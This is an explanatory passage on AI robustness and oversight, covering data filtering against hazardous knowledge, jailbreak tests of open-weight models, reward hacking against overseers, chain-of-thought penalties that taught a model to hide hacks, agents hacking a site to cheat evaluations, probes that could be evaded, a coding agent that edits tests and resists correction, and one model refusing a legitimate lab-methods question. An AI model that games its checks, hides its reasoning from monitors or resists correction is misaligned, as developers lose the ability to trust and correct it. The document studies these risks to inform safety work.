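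| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the second version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points higher, so the filters had little knowledge to remove. A leading model would know far more biology and might work out some of the missing facts from related material.

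O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the hazardous topics, going through them twice. The models remained substantially resistant throughout the attack, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after pre-training had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had disabled the circuit breakers, restored none of the missing knowledge.

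Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breakers stopped this, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can search for the right passage could also read it without the model. This is reassuring when a single passage contains the answer, but less so when a capable agent can find and combine dozens of papers its user would not understand.

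### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks would cost about $50 in rented computing time. Training the model in the first place took roughly 1,500 times as many chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands.

They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The test questions and papers used in their study came from a project that cost more than $200,000. An attacker wouldn't need the questions, so that figure is too high, but collecting dangerous material would probably be harder than collecting a harmless substitute.

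When the missing data is easy to get, filtering offers much less protection. Maiwald and colleagues tested this on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights without viral proteins. Filtering made the largest models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but left them equally good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model.

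Developers have sometimes cited filtering pretraining data as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Recovering the filtered capabilities cost more for larger models, but a cost of $80 would not stop anyone with the necessary skills and data.

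A developer can also use the discarded documents to train the model to be worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then took one step after every 50 normal training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The model, which had about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone.

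The advantage grew from 3 times at the smallest size to 20 times at the largest, which is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. These figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because learning to predict medical text is a different task from answering exam questions.

Filters also discard useful material. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers hazardous knowledge into a small set of weights that the developer can delete before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this kind of training can produce two models, and the developer could keep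 the complete one for trusted users.

### Tests of open models in 2026

Attackers have had little reason to retrain some leading open-weight models, because prompts were enough to bypass their safeguards. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly. Three attacks then broke it almost every time, and they took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of human effort. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

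*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found more mixed results. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of 31 public prompt injection attacks hijacked it. But it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved writing working exploits for software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models in the comparison.

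CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test versions with the refusals removed. Good resistance to adversarial prompts helps when a company offers GLM-5.2 through its own service, especially against prompt injection, where the attacker has no access to the weights. It gives almost no protection against a malicious user who runs a private copy.

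For such users, the main limit is what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shortly before the planned release of its weights in July. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or cyberattacks, but it was much less capable than the best US models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
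| Progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had also switched off the US models' filters, which ordinary users cannot do. The difference between what the public can get from Kimi K3 and from those US models is therefore probably smaller than the difference in their scores.

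The capability gap may not last long. CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted AISI's warning that defenders have a "short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

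### The case for releasing weights

Open weights let people adapt a model, study it and run it on their own machines without sending private data to a company. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models make AI more transparent and spread power more widely. Robustness research also relies heavily on open models, because outsiders can retrain a closed model only if its developer allows it, and even then they can't attack it with full knowledge of its weights.

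Open models also help people whose legitimate work sets off other companies' filters. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher asked several models to explain a laboratory method for analysing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An expert colleague graded the best answers from two open-weight models at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%, and one of the 85% answers cost five cents. The comparison covered only this one question.

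Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would mostly hurt firms that can't afford the largest US companies' fees.

None of these benefits requires safeguards that survive tampering. A developer can instead assume that attackers will remove the safeguards and ask how much harm the model could then do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3.

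This is a stronger argument for release than a low jailbreak rate, because the test includes the retraining a real attacker could do. But it supports releasing only models that are too weak to do serious damage. A developer also has to allow for future improvements in fine-tuning methods and tools, since it cannot recall released weights.

### Is missing knowledge a form of robustness?

A jailbreak can still make a filtered model attempt an answer, but the answer will be of little use because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Unlike refusal, this protection does not depend on anyone having foreseen the wording of the prompt, but it disappears once the prompt supplies the missing facts. Missing knowledge is a property of the weights and reduces the harm that some attacks can do, but it is better described as a limit on capability than as robustness, because the model does not detect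 or resist the attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They cite two studies in which researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models less robust to certain attacks. Those researchers speculated that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

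If this distinction is right, hacking will be harder to filter out than virology, because writing an exploit draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Filtering would do even less against prompt injection, because an email assistant needs no specialist knowledge to forward its user's private messages to a stranger.

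## Why would interpretability and oversight need robust models?

The attackers discussed so far have been people, but a model can also learn to exploit another model during training. Developers increasingly use AI models to score and check other AI models, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from FAR.AI, argues that most plans for making advanced AI safe will fail if those checkers are easy to exploit. The argument is stronger when a model trains on its checker's scores than when the checker only monitors it. Interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, has a related problem, because researchers can observe a model's inner workings only on inputs that someone has run.

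### Training against an overseer

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to write good summaries. People can't rate the millions of summaries it will produce during training, so they rate a few thousand, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the reward model is the chatbot's overseer. The argument for robustness goes like this:

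1. The overseer is often a model, because people are too slow or can't judge the work.
2. Like other trained networks, the overseer gets some inputs wrong.
3. Training rewards the main model for whatever the overseer scores highly, including outputs that it scores highly by mistake.
4. Those outputs therefore become more common as training goes on.
5. An overseer that was accurate on the outputs it was tested on can end up wrong about most of what the trained model produces.

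For example, suppose the reward model is accurate except on one kind of gibberish, to which it gives the highest scores. If one output in 10,000 is such gibberish, a test on 1,000 random outputs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. But a training run that generates a million outputs will include about 100 gibberish ones, and each trains the chatbot to produce more. FAR.AI's essay notes that actual reward models for language do give high scores to gibberish.

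Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. In the terms of adversarial machine learning, it is an attack on the overseer, and the main model's output is the adversarial input. The model doesn't need bad intentions, since a simple training algorithm can find the overseer's errors. Human overseers are vulnerable too. In one experiment, a system fooled its human raters by learning to look as if it were grasping an object.

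Capable agents can take much more extreme steps to cheat. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026 to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

### Which methods are most exposed?

A helper is any model or tool that helps train or check the main model. The risk depends on whether the main model can exploit its helper and whether it has any incentive to. FAR.AI rated five approaches on both counts, using its own judgement rather than measurements.

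| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing and interpretability | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

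Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two models debate a question in front of a judge. Scalable oversight protects against a model that fools only the person, but not against one that also fools the AI helping them.

Imitation is safer because a model trained to copy human examples isn't rewarded for fooling anyone, but the model ends up at roughly human level. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to get past that limit by having a model trained by imitation split a hard question among copies of itself, then training a new model to imitate the whole group. Each copy has information about the others' weaknesses, so the table lists its ability to exploit them as high, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. One bad answer could still spread to the other copies.

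Repeated audits can let a bad model through, even though the auditing tools' verdicts don't feed directly into training. A company that has spent heavily on a model will probably not discard it after one failed check, but will adjust the training and check again. If a check wrongly passes 5% of bad models, and the company makes 20 independent attempts that all produce bad models, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

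### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has published an unusually direct example of training against an overseer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

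| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in its solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's reasoning alone might have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had apparently risen by a quarter. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose fourfold, from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the model's thoughts, the wording stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change.

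This was a small run that Google didn't use for any product, and at the end of it the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. It is good evidence for steps 3 and 4 of the argument, but weaker evidence that the overseer has to be robust, because Google's answer was to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring but doesn't stop the hacks. To penalise those, a developer still needs a grader that can recognise them in the finished work.

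### Can human feedback correct the overseer?

Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that companies could manage misuse without robust models, also disputed FAR.AI's claim about RLHF. In practice, developers keep collecting human ratings while the model trains. If the chatbot starts producing gibberish that the reward model scores highly, people will mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. The reward model only has to be right about what the chatbot currently produces, not about every possible output.

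On this view, a lack of robustness just means that the developer needs more ratings, so Greenblatt treats it as a problem of sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. He expects the problem to shrink because larger models generally learn more from each example. He also doubts that a hacked reward model is very dangerous, since it usually results in a worse product, which the company has a strong incentive to fix. But he accepts that the people giving the ratings must not be fooled.

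One of the essay's writers agreed with much of this but thought that the number of ratings needed could be enormous. Suppose an overseer's errors depend on 20 features of an output, each either present or absent. Twenty corrections might be enough if the overseer can learn about each feature separately, but it needs more than a million if it has to see every combination. Attempts to defend the Go program KataGo were closer to the second case, because the program learned to handle the attacks it had seen but then lost to variations on them.

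Developers also limit reward hacking by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Training then aims for the highest value of

average score − β × distance from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β)

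Suppose the original model produces a certain exploit once in a million outputs, and the overseer scores it 10 points higher than everything else. If β is 1, the exploit's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it makes up about 2% of the new model's outputs. If β is 0.5, the factor is e²⁰, and the exploit makes up 99.8%.

A strong penalty can therefore make up for a fairly bad overseer. But the formula treats a brilliant answer the same as an exploit with the same score and original probability. The penalty works well when the original model already gives good answers quite often and training only has to make them more common. It helps much less when training is meant to teach a model to do things no person can do, which is also when human ratings are slowest and least reliable. Greenblatt pointed out that a developer can skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices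 between answers, as SecAlign does with its pairs. That removes the exploitable model from ordinary RLHF, but not from methods in which AI helps people judge.

Greenblatt's objection seems right for most of what chatbots do today, because people can tell a good summary from gibberish. It is less convincing for a large program or a long scientific argument. If a rater rewards bad behaviour without noticing, later corrections might remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. The Google run shows that the second outcome is possible.

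### Do agents look for their overseer's errors?

Other critics think it is wrong to assume that an AI will search for flaws in whatever evaluates it. Many inputs can make a chatbot misbehave, but the chatbot doesn't go looking for them. A person might sensibly refuse to read a book that a genie had written to be as convincing as possible, whether or not it was true. An agent with roughly the right values could likewise avoid situations in which its own judgement was likely to fail.

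Whether this works depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Some agents generate many possible plans, score each with a learned estimate of how good the outcome would be, and carry out the highest-scoring one. Such an agent searches for errors in its own estimates, even if nobody intended it to. If one plan in 100,000 gets an absurdly high score by mistake, an agent that considers a million plans will probably choose one of those. An agent that imitates people, or that settles for a plan they would find normal, is much less likely to choose a plan because its score is wrong.

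The objection also applies better to finished agents than to training. During training, the algorithm that adjusts the weights favours whatever scores well, even if the model isn't trying to exploit anything. Researchers can measure whether this produces a model that deliberately seeks high scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If that is correct, developers can't assume that ordinary training on a wide range of tasks will produce a well-designed agent.

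### What interpretability can show

Some interpretability tools reveal what a model is doing on a particular input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to translate its activations into English and back:

1. The first copy receives a list of activations h and writes a short description of it.
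2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations, producing ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this tool uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

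A finding like this covers only the inputs the auditors ran. To predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried, researchers need a general account of how it works, much as a programmer can read a program's code instead of testing every case. Suppose they conclude that an image classifier recognises dogs by their ears and muzzles. This account implies that invisibly small changes to the pixels won't change the answer. In an ordinary classifier such changes can change the answer, so the account is wrong about some inputs even if it fits every normal photograph.

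The same reasoning applies to any model with hidden weaknesses. A simple account of the model will leave out the patterns that attackers exploit, and an account that includes them all may be too complicated to use. This is a good reason to think guarantees from interpretability would require a robust model. Interpretability can still be useful without one, because an auditor who finds a model planning to cheat on a single input has learned something important. But detectors that read a model's internal activations can themselves be fooled.

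### Are robust models easier to read?

Robust image classifiers do seem easier to interpret. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues looked at which pixels most affect a classifier's answer. A map of these pixels looks like random noise for ordinary classifiers, but tends to follow the object's edges and shapes for classifiers with adversarial training. A large enough attack on a robust classifier also tends to make the picture look like something from another class, as Bartoldson and colleagues saw in some of their test images. Gorton and Lewis's sparse autoencoder also worked better on robust classifiers.

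We would expect this if adversarial training moves a classifier from non-robust features, which people generally can't see, to patterns they can see. But robust classifiers still disagree with people about unfamiliar pictures. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence also showed that a model can have readable attacks without being robust.

A model may also become easier to interpret without any adversarial training. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier, could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's confusing neurons mostly to flaws in the network's design, not to superposition. With ordinary design improvements from later years, and no change in size or training data, 99–100%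 of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, robustness is one way to get readable features but is not required. Knowing what a neuron usually responds to still doesn't tell us everything that could activate it, and an attacker needs to find only one exception. It is also unclear how far the image results apply to language models.

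### Interpretability as one layer

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that interpretability alone could make advanced AI safe. Supporters of that idea argue that a deceptive AI can easily fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda used to agree, but now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their results against. Models also seem to contain many odd rules for rare cases. If researchers understand 99% of a model and find no sign of deception, it could still be in the other 1%. A capable model might even learn to think in ways that researchers can't interpret with their tools.

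Nanda doubts that any current method will give highly reliable protection against an AI far more intelligent than people. He suggests defining "highly reliable" roughly as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. But he still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because even an inaccurate tool helps if it makes different mistakes from the others.

A tool that nobody relies on for a guarantee can still be useful if it makes some errors, which weakens the claim that interpretability needs robust models. It matters more whether one trick can get past every check. If three checks each miss 10% of bad actions, together they miss 0.1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when the same actions fool all three.

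The largest interpretability teams have moved in the direction Nanda recommends. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from fully reverse-engineering networks to solving more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

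The need is urgent mainly because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

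Monitors that read activations could make up for some of this loss. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it. Penalising the model whenever such a probe fires could, by FAR.AI's argument, teach it to hack without setting off the probe, just as the model in Google's run learned to hack without mentioning it. Using the probe only as a monitor avoids most of this pressure, provided the developer doesn't keep retraining the model until the probe stops firing.

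### Robustly pursuing the wrong goal

Robustness also depends on good oversight. A robust model behaves as its developer intended, but developers can only train for a target they can measure. If the target is wrong, the model may stick to the wrong behaviour under pressure.

Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for passing tests, and the agent learns to pass them by any means, including editing the tests. The company then trains it to resist prompt injections and manipulative users. The agent is now harder to hijack, but it still edits the tests. If it has also learned to distrust unusual instructions, it may be harder to persuade to stop. Safeguards against retraining could make it harder for even the developer to correct the agent.

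The order in which models are made robust matters. According to FAR.AI's essay, a main model that has good goals but is easy to exploit need not be dangerous, especially if it can improve itself. An exploitable overseer is more worrying because it can give the main model bad goals. The essay warns against equating robustness with safety and recommends aiming to close the gap between average-case and worst-case performance.

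An exploitable main model is still a risk when outsiders attack it. According to the essay, a powerful AI would be an attractive target for hostile governments, and its good intentions would not be enough if those governments could trick it into acting against people's interests.

### Exploitable models are easier to test

Weaknesses in the main model can also help the people checking it. Suppose an AI agent has secretly broken into one of its developer's servers. If testers can jailbreak the agent, they may get it to reveal the break-in, whereas a fully robust agent could keep it hidden. On this view, the ideal is a robust overseer and a main model with a few weaknesses that only its developers know about.

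Secret weaknesses are risky because an attacker might discover them, though some researchers have suggested using cryptography to hide them from anyone who doesn't know how they were made. Their advantage to testers may also be temporary. An AI capable enough to improve its own training could remove its weaknesses, possibly around the time testers most needed them. Jailbreaks of less capable models could still provide an early warning. This objection is therefore a reason to make overseers robust before the models they oversee, but not to leave overseers vulnerable.

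### Will robustness come in time?

The essay gave rough odds for when researchers will solve adversarial robustness, relative to the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Robustness is solved | Subjective probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

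These odds imply an 80% chance that the first transformative AI will arrive while models are still exploitable, even by the essay's low bar for "solved", which requires only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. An AI that attackers could always trick into giving them 10% more in a trade, for example, would meet that bar. The odds are guesses from March 2023, before most of the results on language models, so they are best read as a record of how pessimistic some specialists were.

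One argument that robustness will be solved late is that once much of the economy depends on AI, companies and governments will have strong reasons to pay for it, and AI could do much of the research. Cryptography is a hopeful precedent. For centuries, people broke one code after another. The Data Encryption Standard appeared in 1975 and was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, had survived more than two decades of scrutiny when the essay came out. The argument that robustness will never be solved is that attackers will benefit from better AI too. Human intelligence also hasn't made people immune to manipulation, as the victims of cults show.

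FAR.AI's own preference in 2023 was for methods that tolerate exploitable models, which it considered more neglected than robustness research and possibly easier to make progress on. The essay suggests several:

- Prevent the main model from querying the tools that will check it, so that it can't practise against them.
- Use several very different checks, so that one trick is less likely to beat them all.
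- When an overseer learns to recognise an exploit, return the main model to a version from before it learned that exploit, and train it again.

The last method makes the overseer's job much easier, because the overseer can be fooled at first as long as it doesn't keep falling for the same trick. This method requires extra training, and someone still has to notice that the overseer was fooled. The system also still needs some part that its developers can trust, but that part can be much smaller and simpler than the model it protects against.
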